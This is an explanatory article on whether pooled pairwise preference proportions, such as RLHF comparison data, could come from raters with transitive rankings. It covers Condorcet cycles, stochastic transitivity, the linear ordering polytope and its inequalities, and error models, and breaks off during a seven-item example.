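# Testing whether pooled pairwise preferences could have come from transitive raters

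## Pairwise judgments, transitivity and the pooling of many raters

Pairwise comparison measures preference by showing people two items at a time and asking which they prefer. Psychologists use it with gambles, economists with snack foods, and companies that build language models with pairs of answers to the same question. One person rarely judges every pair often enough to give stable figures, so researchers usually pool many people's answers and keep one number per pair, the share of answers that favored one item over the other.

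Pooling judgments loses information about individual raters. If 60% of the judgments favour A over B, every rater may pick A six times in ten, or six raters in ten may always pick A. Pooled shares can also form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, but this often doesn't show that the raters themselves are inconsistent. Working out when it does takes both geometry and statistics, and has some practical importance now that developers train language models on pooled judgments.

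### From two responses to a reward model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them, which is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Last, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

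A rater simply picks the response they prefer from a pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Somebody asks who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that office-holders change. The rater prefers the second. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. But Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

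Projects pool judgments in different ways. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA gathered three to five judgments on each of about 40,000 pairs, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Pairs that came out at zero stayed in the dataset but were not used to train the reward model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) allowed no ties and took a majority vote of at least three raters. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), many prominent deployments take a majority vote and treat the minority as noise. A pair that split raters two to one then gets the same label as a unanimous one,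 so the labels lose the record of disagreement that a test of transitivity needs.

The pooled proportion p_ij is the share of all raters' judgments on items i and j that favour i, and p_ji = 1 − p_ij. Halpern and colleagues define the population version as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers i to j. They point out that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable, each giving a noisy reading of one common truth.

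How reasonable it is to treat disagreement between raters as error depends on their instructions. Much "preference" data comes from raters following an external rubric, and their disagreements may well be errors. The 3,603 raters of the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced, had to follow their own opinion, so their disagreements need not be. Individual raters are also inconsistent over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That figure is rough because it comes from only ten people, but a pooled proportion plainly mixes differences between people with inconsistency within each person.

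To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response i has one score r_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise −log P(chosen beats rejected), summed over the dataset. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's, and the push is strongest when the model had ranked the pair the wrong way round.

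Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If two thirds of judgments favour A over B and two thirds favour B over C, the odds are 2 to 1 each time, so the model requires odds of 4 to 1, or a proportion of 0.8, for A over C. The pooled judgments of real people need not match that proportion.

### One rater's transitivity, and Condorcet's three raters

A rater's preferences are transitive if, whenever the rater prefers A to B and B to C, the rater also prefers A to C. With three items and no ties, a rater can answer the three pairwise questions in eight ways. Six of them match a ranking. The other two are cycles, in which the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse.

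Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that banning ties leaves no room for indifference, so a transitive rater in a forced-choice task must hold a complete strict ranking. Transitivity alone does not require this, and a person who finds two responses equally good may give odd-looking answers only because they had to pick one.

Transitivity in this sense belongs to one person at one time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 what can happen when one asks it of a group. Take three raters, each with a perfectly good ranking:

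| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A≻B≻C | A | B | A |
| Second | B≻C≻A | B | B | C |
| Third | C≻A≻B | A | C | C |
| Pooled | | 2/3 for A | 2/3 for B | 2/3 for C |

The proportions are 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3 round the circle. This is a majority cycle, and no rater in the table has a cycle.

The example also works with unequal groups. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) treat the three rankings as three types of annotator and let their shares vary. A loses to B only among the second type, B loses to C only among the third, and C loses to A only among the first, so the majorities cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the population. If the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, then 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A.

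Papers on RLHF do not always distinguish cycles in one person's preferences from cycles in the majority preferences of a group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states without qualification that human preferences exhibit cycles, explains this by different attributes dominating different comparisons, and lists disagreement among annotators as a separate problem. The explanation describes a single person with cyclic preferences. Such people may exist, but a majority cycle in pooled data is poor evidence of them, because disagreement among transitive raters could produce it too.

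Pooled judgments can also come from a single person on different days. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two places to meet. Out of thirty offers of each pair, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The student begins to doubt the adviser's rationality. But the adviser teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching that day. Her preferences on any given day are therefore transitive, even though her pooled choices form a cycle.

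### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Researchers have tried for decades to carry transitivity over from answers to proportions. The three usual versions start from the same premise, that p_12 and p_23 are both at least 1/2, and differ in what they then require of p_13. In the form that Si (2026) gives in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, an economics paper on pooled choices, they are:

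- Weak stochastic transitivity: p_13 ≥ 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p_13 > min(p_12, p_23), or else all three proportions are equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p_13 ≥ max(p_12, p_23), with a strict inequality if p_12 and p_23 both exceed 1/2.

Each condition must hold for every three items, in every order that satisfies the premise. The strong form implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. The weak form means that the majorities contain no cycle. The strong form also restricts the size of the majorities. Bradley–Terry satisfies the strong form because the score gap between items 1 and 3 is the sum of the gaps between items 1 and 2 and between items 2 and 3.

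Suppose there is one true ranking, and every answer follows it except for random slips, which happen less than half the time on any pair. The majorities then reproduce the ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity must hold. A violation therefore shows that no such single ranking exists, which people mistake for intransitivity. Transitive raters can produce a violation if they hold different rankings. Condorcet's raters hold three between them, and their p_AC of 1/3 breaks all three conditions.

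Pooled preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. Si cites a snack food experiment by the economist John Clithero in which the pooled proportion choosing KitKat over M&M's was 0.84, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 0.58, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 0.61. The majority preferences are consistent with a single ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. The moderate form holds narrowly, since 0.61 is more than 0.58. The strong form fails because it requires the third proportion to be at least 0.84. A Bradley–Terry model with scores that match the first two proportions would predict about 0.88 for the third.

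Perhaps a KitKat and a packet of Fruit Snacks are so unlike that people struggle to compare them and answer half at random. That is a respectable hypothesis. It is also unnecessary, because the following population produces exactly the same three numbers:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat ≻ M&M's ≻ Fruit Snacks |
| 3% | KitKat ≻ Fruit Snacks ≻ M&M's |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks ≻ KitKat ≻ M&M's |
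| 16% | Fruit Snacks ≻ M&M's ≻ KitKat |

Everyone in this hypothetical population has a fixed ranking and always chooses according to it. The 39% who rank Fruit Snacks first lower both chocolates' scores against Fruit Snacks, but most of them agree with everyone else about KitKat versus M&M's. Nobody knows whether the real participants divided this way, and other mixes may also fit. But if even one population of transitive people could have produced the figures, the figures cannot show that anyone was intransitive.

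### Two meanings of "random utility"

"Random utility" has a wide and a narrow use, so two correct results in the literature can appear to contradict each other. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that a random utility model may fail even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a broad class of random utility models always satisfies the weak form.

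In the broad sense, a random utility model is any probability distribution over complete rankings. Each judgment follows a ranking drawn from the distribution, and p_ij is the total probability of the rankings that put i above j. Condorcet's three raters and the snack population above are both random utility models in this sense. A less ambiguous name is the random-preference model.

In the narrow use, every item has a fixed score, and each judgment adds an independent random error to each item's score, drawn from the same distribution for all items. The item with the higher total wins. Bradley–Terry is one such model, with errors from a Gumbel distribution. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the majorities in these models are transitive. The difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is symmetric about zero, so i beats j more than half the time exactly when i has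 the higher fixed score. The majorities therefore follow the order of the scores and cannot form a cycle. The strong form also holds, as *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) notes. The chance of winning never falls as the score gap widens, and the gap from first to third is at least as wide as either gap inside it.

Every narrow model is also a wide one, because each draw of the errors puts the items in some order. The reverse fails as soon as the errors are not identically distributed. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with a set of four dice named after the statistician Bradley Efron. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has six 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. No two dice share a number, so every throw of all four ranks them from highest to lowest, and the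 cycle appears only when the pairwise results are averaged over many throws.

When a paper reports that pooled data "reject random utility", the result casts doubt on the raters' transitivity only if the data reject the wide kind. Rejecting the narrow kind rules out a single set of scores with uniform noise, and ordinary disagreement among raters can cause that rejection.

Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity even when no mixture of transitive rankings could have produced them. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student's friend has an adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The adviser's majority choices are transitive, so he looks more sensible than the student's own adviser. But if he always chose the nearer option, he would be nearer to B than to A on only 10% of days, and nearer to C than to B on only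 10%. He would therefore rank A first, B second and C third on at least 80% of days, and choose A over C at least that often. Given the other two percentages, no mixture of rankings can produce the observed 70%. This limit follows from the triangle inequality.

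## Which pooled proportions transitive raters can produce

Ask a rater three questions about three items: does 1 beat 2, does 2 beat 3, and does 3 beat 1? Write 1 for yes and 0 for no. A rater with a ranking gives one of six lists of answers:

| Ranking | 1 beats 2 | 2 beats 3 | 3 beats 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1≻2≻3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2≻3≻1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3≻1≻2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
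| 1≻3≻2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2≻1≻3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3≻2≻1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two cycles, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, are missing from the table.

A population's pooled proportions are the weighted average of its members' lists, provided the same mix of raters judges every pair. For example, if 60% of raters hold 1≻2≻3 and 40% hold 2≻3≻1, then p_12 = 0.6, p_23 = 1 and p_31 = 0.4.

The three proportions can also be read as the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Each ranking is a corner of the cube, and a population's point is the average of its members' corners. The points that populations of transitive raters can produce form a flat-faced solid called the linear ordering polytope (a polytope is such a solid in any number of dimensions). With n items there is one coordinate for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and one corner for each of the n! rankings, so five items give 10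 coordinates and 120 corners. Transitive raters could have produced a set of proportions if and only if the corresponding point lies in this polytope.

### The triangle inequality

Every total in the table is 1 or 2, because only a cycle could total 0 or 3. The average total across raters must therefore lie between 1 and 2, however many raters hold each ranking. That average is the cyclic sum S, so

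1 ≤ p_12 + p_23 + p_31 ≤ 2.

The amount by which S exceeds 1 is the share of raters whose rankings total 2.

Replacing p_31 with 1 − p_13 gives another form of the same condition:

p_12 + p_23 − 1 ≤ p_13 ≤ p_12 + p_23.

The name comes from the right-hand half, which has the same form as the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined.

For three items, this condition is enough. The planes S = 1 and S = 2 each cut one corner off the cube. Each plane passes through three of the remaining corners, so the cuts create no new ones. The corners of the remaining solid are the six rankings, and every point in the solid is a weighted average of them.

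Suppose p_12 = 0.6, p_23 = 0.6 and p_13 = 0.4. The majorities form a cycle, since 60% of judgments favour 3 over 1. But S is 1.8, so some population of transitive raters must fit, and 80% of its raters must hold rankings that total 2. Five raters produce these proportions if one holds 1≻2≻3, two hold 2≻3≻1, one holds 3≻1≻2 and one holds 1≻3≻2. Three of the five then prefer 1 to 2, three prefer 2 to 3, and three prefer 3 to 1.

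No population of transitive raters can produce p_12 = 0.9, p_23 = 0.9 and p_13 = 0.6, an example from Si. The majorities contain no cycle, but p_31 is 0.4, so S is 2.2, which is above the limit of 2. As with the adviser who picked A over C only 70% of the time, p_13 would have to be at least 0.8. The example remains impossible if each person chooses noisily, which Si also allows, as long as that person's own choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For someone who leans towards 1≻2≻3, this condition makes p_13 at least as large as p_12, so S is at most 1 + p_23, which can't exceed 2. The other leanings also keep S at or below 2.

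| Example | p_12 | p_23 | p_13 | S | Majority cycle? | Can rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack foods | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.81 | No | Yes |
| Condorcet's raters | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The five raters above | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Si, first example | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | No | No |
| Si, second example | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.2 | Yes | No |

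When transitive raters produce a majority cycle among three items, the three majorities average at most two thirds, and Condorcet's raters reach that limit.

The triangle inequality excludes many possible sets of proportions. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober compare the volume of the polytope with that of the whole cube. For three items, the polytope fills two thirds of the cube, while weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. For five items, it fills only 5% of its ten-dimensional cube, although the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had described the random-preference model as "difficult to reject". Volume is a rough guide because real proportions are not spread evenly over the cube. If raters split nearly evenly on every pair, the proportions lie near the centre, well inside the polytope.

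### Why five items are easier than six

With more than three items, the triangle inequality applies to every set of three. Longer circles add no further conditions, because the triangle inequalities already imply them. For example, no ranking has 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3, 3 beating 4 and 4 beating 1, so those four proportions can add up to at most 3. The same limit follows from adding the triangle inequality for items 1, 2 and 3 to the one for items 1, 3 and 4. The total is at most 4 and includes p_31 + p_13, which is always 1, so the other four proportions add up to at most 3.

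The economist Jacob Marschak set out the triangle inequalities in 1960. That year, he and H. D. Block also showed that mixtures of rankings produce exactly the same pairwise proportions as random utilities that may depend on one another in any way but never tie. Marschak conjectured that the triangle inequalities were the only conditions on these proportions. Michèle Cohen and Jean-Claude Falmagne had a counterexample in a manuscript by 1978 but did not publish it until 1990. Together with the requirement that every proportion lie between 0 and 1, the triangle inequalities are sufficient for up to five items but not for six or more. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) credits this result to Dridi's *Sur les distributions binaires associées à des distributions ordinales* (1980).

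Pooled proportions can satisfy the triangle inequality for every set of three items even when no population of transitive raters could have produced them. Suppose there are six items, A, B, C, X, Y and Z. Every judgment favours X over B and C, Y over A and C, and Z over A and B, while judgments on each of the other nine pairs split evenly. All 20 sets of three items then satisfy the triangle inequality. But a rater who preferred A to X and B to Y would have A above X, X above B, B above Y and Y above A, which is a cycle. The same happens with any two of the pairs A–X, B–Y and C–Z, so each transitive rater can favour A, B or C on at most one of them. The proportions p_AX, p_BY and p_CZ can therefore add up to at most 1 if all raters are transitive, but here they add up to 1.5.

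The general condition is the fence inequality, which also covers raters who sometimes put A, B or C first on the six crossed pairs, such as A–Y or B–X:

(p_AX + p_BY + p_CZ) − (p_AY + p_AZ + p_BX + p_BZ + p_CX + p_CY) ≤ 1.

This bound also follows from counting. A rater who prefers A to X and B to Y must also prefer A to Y or B to X, because otherwise the preferences would form a cycle. So two wins on the matched pairs imply at least one win on the crossed pairs, and three imply at least three. The number of matched wins minus the number of crossed wins therefore never exceeds 1 for any ranking, and neither does its average over rankings.

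Two fields found this inequality independently. In *Facets of the linear ordering polytope*, Doignon, Fiorini and Joret (2005) trace the question of which pairwise probabilities random rankings can generate to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1953 and to Block and Marschak. Nimrod Megiddo recast it as a question about a polytope in 1977. Meanwhile, operations researchers were studying how to find the best single ordering of a set of items, given a score for placing each item ahead of each other item. Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard Reinelt built a polytope for that purpose and published the fence inequality in 1985. People realised only some years later that the two polytopes were the same. By the mid-1990s researchers had found several larger families of inequalities, some by attaching weights to the fence inequality or replacing its pattern of crossed pairs with other graphs.

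The full list grows very quickly. Each inequality on the shortest possible list corresponds to one flat face of the polytope, and Doignon and Rexhep collect the known counts:

| Items | Pairs | Rankings | Inequalities in the shortest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 40 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 910 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 28 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 |

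For five items, 20 of the 40 inequalities are triangle inequalities, and the other 20 keep the proportions between 0 and 1. For six items, only 70 of the 910 inequalities are of these two types.

### Checking membership without the full list

A researcher with more items can work from the rankings instead of the faces. The researcher gives each ranking an unknown weight of zero or more and requires, for each pair, that the weights of the rankings with i above j add up to p_ij. This is a linear program, for which standard software exists. Any solution is a population that fits the proportions. If there is no solution, the point lies outside the polytope.

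The difficulty is the number of rankings, which is about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 items. *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, by Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma, avoids listing them all. It gives rankings weights, requires the rankings that place i above j to have a combined weight of at least p_ij for every ordered pair, and finds the smallest total weight that meets these requirements. The total is at least 1 because p_ij and p_ji add up to 1. The minimum equals 1 exactly when some population of transitive raters fits the proportions. For the proportions 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the minimum is 1.1, so no such population fits.

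The algorithm starts with a few rankings and finds the smallest total weight they allow. The solution also assigns a value to each possible comparison, such as "1 beats 2". Adding a ranking can lower the total only if the values of the comparisons it satisfies add up to more than 1, so the algorithm searches for such a ranking, adds it and solves again. When no such ranking exists, the total is the minimum. In the three-item example, a value of 1/2 for each of "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1" proves that the minimum is 1.1. No ranking satisfies more than two of these comparisons, so the values for any ranking add up to at most 1, while the three proportions add up to 2.2, half of which is 1.1. This proof is the triangle inequality again. With more items, the same procedure can find a violated inequality that nobody has listed.

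Smeulders and colleagues tried the algorithm on artificial proportions for 20 items. Ten sets of completely random proportions all lay outside the polytope, and the algorithm established this in 6.2 seconds on average. It took longer to confirm that proportions from a mixture of rankings lay inside the polytope, averaging 1,249 seconds for mixtures of five rankings and 32 seconds for mixtures of 20. They tested only five sets of each kind of mixture.

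Another approach shrinks the linear program itself. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) represent a ranking as a path through a network. Each step on the path adds one item to the ranking, from the bottom up. Raters who have placed the same items so far, in whatever order, are at the same point in the network. The program then needs only the share of raters who take each step, and p_ij is the share who add i when j is already in place. With n items, there are n × 2^(n−1) possible steps. That is 1,024 for eight items, compared with 40,320 rankings and hundreds of millions of faces, but still about 10 million for 20 items.

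No method is likely to stay fast as the number of items grows. In the algorithm of Smeulders and colleagues, the search for a new ranking is the best-ordering problem from operations research, which is NP-hard. Doignon and Rexhep explain that a complete list of inequalities that grew only moderately with the number of items would make this problem easy and so prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Davis-Stober and colleagues add that every reformulation of the kind they use must grow exponentially.

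It is much easier to check whether transitive raters could have produced the proportions if their rankings share some structure. Suppose the items lie along a line, say curries from mild to hot, and each rater has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Smeulders and colleagues prove that such raters can produce the proportions exactly when p_ij ≤ p_ik for every item j that lies between i and k. The condition is necessary because anyone who prefers a mild curry to a medium one must also prefer the mild one to a hot one. Assuming that rankings follow a shared line is much stronger than assuming transitivity, so proportions that fail the condition may still come from transitive raters.

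### Many populations behind the same proportions

If one population fits the pooled proportions, others usually do too. The proportions 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 also come from five raters, two with the ranking 1≻2≻3 and one each with 2≻3≻1, 3≻1≻2 and 3≻2≻1. Here 40% of raters hold 1≻2≻3, compared with 20% in the earlier population. Across all the populations that fit, this share can be anything from 20% to 40%.

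How tightly the proportions constrain the mixture of rankings depends on where they lie in the polytope. Condorcet's proportions lie on a face where S = 2, so only the three rankings that total 2 can have any weight, and each must have exactly a third. At the centre, where every proportion is 1/2, very different mixtures are possible. Half the raters may hold one ranking and the other half its reverse, or every possible ranking may be equally common. Smeulders and colleagues explain their running times in the same way. A mixture of many rankings tends to lie nearer the centre, where far more combinations of rankings produce the same proportions, so the algorithm finds one sooner.

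The proportions also don't determine how many different rankings the raters hold. Si notes that a population never needs more types of people than the number of pairs plus one. Five items form 10 pairs, so 11 rankings are enough to reproduce any given proportions in the polytope, even if the real raters hold all 120.

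## What passing or failing the test says about the raters

Pooled proportions pass the test if they lie in the linear ordering polytope and fail otherwise. Researchers estimate the proportions from a limited number of judgments, so a narrow failure may be due to chance. But even exact proportions would leave much unknown about the raters.

### Why disagreement cannot cause a failure

If one rater answered the same questions many times, that rater's proportions would form a point in the cube, just as the pooled proportions do. If the rater always followed one ranking, the point would be at a corner of the polytope. The adviser who picked the nearer meeting place followed three rankings in turn, so her point is the average of three corners. The point for a rater who tosses a coin every time is at the centre.

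The polytope is convex, so any weighted average of points in it is also in it. Suppose that rater k supplies a share λ_k of the judgments on every pair and follows ranking r on a share w_kr of occasions. The pool then contains ranking r with weight λ_1·w_1r + λ_2·w_2r + …, with one term for each rater. These weights are never negative and add up to 1 over all the rankings, so the pooled proportions also come from a mixture of rankings. If every rater's own point lies in the polytope, the pooled point does too, so disagreement among the raters can't cause a failure, even when it turns the majorities into a cycle.

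Some careless raters also fall within the polytope. A rater who holds a ranking but slips on a share e of answers, equally often on every pair, is equivalent to one who follows the ranking 1 − 2e of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, since half of the tosses come out right. The rater's point therefore lies on the line from a corner to the centre, for any number of items. Raters who follow a Bradley–Terry model are in the polytope too, because that model is a special case of the random-preference model. A crowd whose members have different Bradley–Terry scores will pass the test, even if no single set of scores fits the pooled data.

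A failure rules out all of these populations. If the same raters judged every pair and counted equally on each, it means that at least one rater's own point lies outside the polytope. This does not show that anyone has intransitive preferences.

### How many answers must be cycles

Suppose each rater answers all three questions about three items once. The rater's pattern of answers totals 3 for one cycle, 0 for the opposite cycle, and 1 or 2 for a ranking. If a share c of the patterns total 3, the average total is at most 3c + 2(1 − c), which is 2 + c. The average total is S, so

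c ≥ S − 2.

By the same reasoning, when S is below 1, at least 1 − S of the patterns are the opposite cycle.

For the proportions 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, S is 2.2, so at least one pattern in five is a cycle. The share could be exactly one in five, with 60% of all patterns being 1≻2≻3, 10% 2≻3≻1 and 10% 3≻1≻2. The bound holds whatever caused the cycles, whether slips, boredom or a misread screen.

The share of cyclic patterns also has an upper limit. Patterns in the first cycle count toward all three of p_12, p_23 and p_31, so their share can't exceed the smallest of the three. Patterns in the opposite cycle count toward none of them, so their share can't exceed 1 minus the largest. Cycles can therefore make up at most 1 minus the difference between the largest and smallest proportions, and some set of patterns always reaches that limit.

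| Example | p_12 | p_23 | p_31 | Fewest cycles | Most cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack foods | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0% | 55% |
| Condorcet's raters | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0% | 100% |
| Si, first example | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% | 50% |
| Si, second example | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 20% | 75% |

### Transitive raters with unequal error

Now suppose that every rater holds the ranking 1≻2≻3 but that some comparisons are harder than others. Raters slip on a share e_12 of answers about items 1 and 2, e_23 about 2 and 3, and e_13 about 1 and 3. Then p_12 = 1 − e_12, p_23 = 1 − e_23 and p_31 = e_13, so

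S = 2 − e_12 − e_23 + e_13.

Equal error rates give S = 2 − e, which is within the limit of 2. S exceeds 2 only if e_13 is larger than e_12 and e_23 combined. For example, if e_12 and e_23 are 10% and e_13 is 40%, the proportions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Raters who all agree on one ranking can produce these proportions if they find 1 and 3 hard to compare, even though no mixture of rankings can.

If the slips are independent, 32.4% of these raters' patterns are cycles in one direction and 0.6% are cycles in the other. Researchers have often taken a lopsided count like this as evidence of intransitive preferences. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum credits the economists Sopher and Gigliotti with noticing in 1993 that transitive people can look intransitive when error rates differ between pairs.

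The first and last items in a ranking might be hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Si gives the example of laptops, which are easy to compare when they differ only in colour but hard when they differ in operating system, speed and storage. This difficulty has to be rather irregular to cause a failure, because even moderate stochastic transitivity keeps each rater's S at or below 2. Under that condition, p_13 is at least as large as one of p_12 and p_23, and the other can't exceed 1.

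Disagreement between raters also makes this kind of failure less likely. Suppose some raters hold 1≻2≻3 and the rest hold the reverse, all with error rates of 10%, 10% and 40%. The first group has an S of 2.2 and the second an S of 0.8. The pooled S exceeds 2 only if more than 86% of raters are in the first group.

Researchers can measure error rates by asking people the same question twice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) sets out the true-and-error model, in which a rater has a true preference on each pair and answers wrongly with a probability e specific to that pair. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of raters reverse their answer, e is about 10%. The calculation doesn't assume that the true preferences are transitive.

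In one experiment that Birnbaum reanalysed, 327 people judged ten pairs of gambles twice. The estimated error rates were unequal, ranging from 4% to 13%, but they were highest for gambles next to each other in the order, at 11% to 13%. For the first three gambles, the rates were 12% and 13% for neighbours and 6% for the outer pair, which lowers S from 2 to 1.81 for raters with the most common ranking. Errors lowered S in all ten sets of three. In one set of gambles from the 2020 reanalysis, Birnbaum estimated error rates of 5%, 6% and 24%, and the pair with the 24% rate was again neighbours in the most common ranking. These results are all for gambles, and other items may behave differently. Still, anyone who blames a failure on unequal error needs evidence that the errors push S in the direction that would cause it.

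It is also unclear how much error to assume. Regenwetter and colleagues find a theory unsatisfying if it allows error rates close to 50%, because a rater who picks an item barely half the time hardly seems to prefer it. Birnbaum answers that a model with no errors is too easy to reject. Someone who lifts a 100-gram and a 105-gram gold coin once each has about a 20% chance of judging the lighter one heavier. Some people choose a 50-50 gamble between $84 and $10 over one between $95 and $12, though probably nobody prefers the first gamble. In a model without errors, such choices count against the theory once there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Birnbaum's point is strongest when S is just above 2, where small errors can explain the failure. The objection to very large errors matters more as S approaches 2.5.

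### How far outside the limits S lies

Si shows how to find the limits for other kinds of rater. The pooled proportions that a population of such raters can produce are exactly the points that a single rater of that kind could have, together with every weighted average of those points. For raters who satisfy any of the three forms of stochastic transitivity, every corner of this set has coordinates of 0, 1/2 or 1, so a rater at a corner either always picks the same item from a given pair or guesses.

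Applied to three items and raters with unequal error, the method gives

1/2 ≤ S ≤ 5/2.

The only assumption about error is that each rater picks the item they prefer at least half the time on every pair. The formula reaches its upper limit for a rater who ranks 1≻2≻3, makes no errors on neighbouring items and guesses between 1 and 3. It reaches its lower limit for the reverse ranking with the same errors. Averages over such raters must lie between these limits, and Si proves that any three proportions within them fit some population of this kind. The limits exclude only 1/24 of the cube, while the triangle inequality excludes a third.

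There are therefore three bands to consider above the middle of the range:

- **S up to 2.** Raters with fixed rankings can produce the proportions without any errors.
- **S above 2 and up to 2.5.** No mixture of rankings fits, but transitive raters with unequal error do. If error is the only cause, it has to be widespread. Since no such rater's own S can exceed 2.5, a pooled S of 2.2 requires at least 40% of raters to have an S above 2.
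- **S above 2.5.** Unequal error is no longer enough. At least one rater must have an S above 2.5, and since no two proportions can add up to more than 2, all three of that rater's proportions must exceed 1/2. The rater usually picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. Letting raters change rankings between occasions doesn't help, because S stays at or below 2.5 on each occasion.

The same bands apply in reverse below 1, with the next boundary at 1/2.

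Some proportions in the second band require both disagreement and unequal error. Si's second example has a majority cycle and an S of 2.2, so neither a single ranking with slips nor a mixture of rankings can explain it, but a mix of two equally common types of rater can. One type ranks 3 first, 1 second and 2 third, with proportions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The other ranks 2 first, 3 second and 1 third, with proportions of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1.

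At exactly 2.5, it is hard to say what the rater prefers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p_12 = 1, p_23 = 1 and p_13 = 1/2. The same proportions could arise because the rater prefers 1 to 3 but can't tell them apart when asked, or because the rater has no preference between them. The second would violate transitivity, since the rater prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3.

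Forced choice creates another difficulty, because transitive raters must pick an item even on pairs where they have no preference. With three items, tossing a coin on those pairs keeps S between 1 and 2, but choosing by habit may push S outside that range. For example, a rater might see that response 1 is more accurate than response 3, be unable to separate either from response 2, and pick the shorter response when undecided. If 3 is the shortest and 1 the longest, the rater picks 1 over 3, 3 over 2 and 2 over 1, which is a complete cycle with an S of 0. Whether it counts as an intransitive preference depends on whether the rater cares about length or just needed some way to choose.

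### Seven or more items

With up to six items, raters who each satisfy strong stochastic transitivity can't cause a failure, even if they disagree. Si shows that they can with seven or more. Raters who satisfy only the moderate form can cause a failure with six or more items.

Si's example is a single rater and seven items in order of quality. Suppose the rater picks the better item 99% of the time when the two are at least three places apart, and 51% of the time when they are closer. There is nothing odd about this person, who can barely distinguish similar items but rarely confuses very different ones. The chance of picking the better item never falls as the distance grows, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. (Its strict form requires the chance to rise slightly with distance, which makes no difference to the result.)

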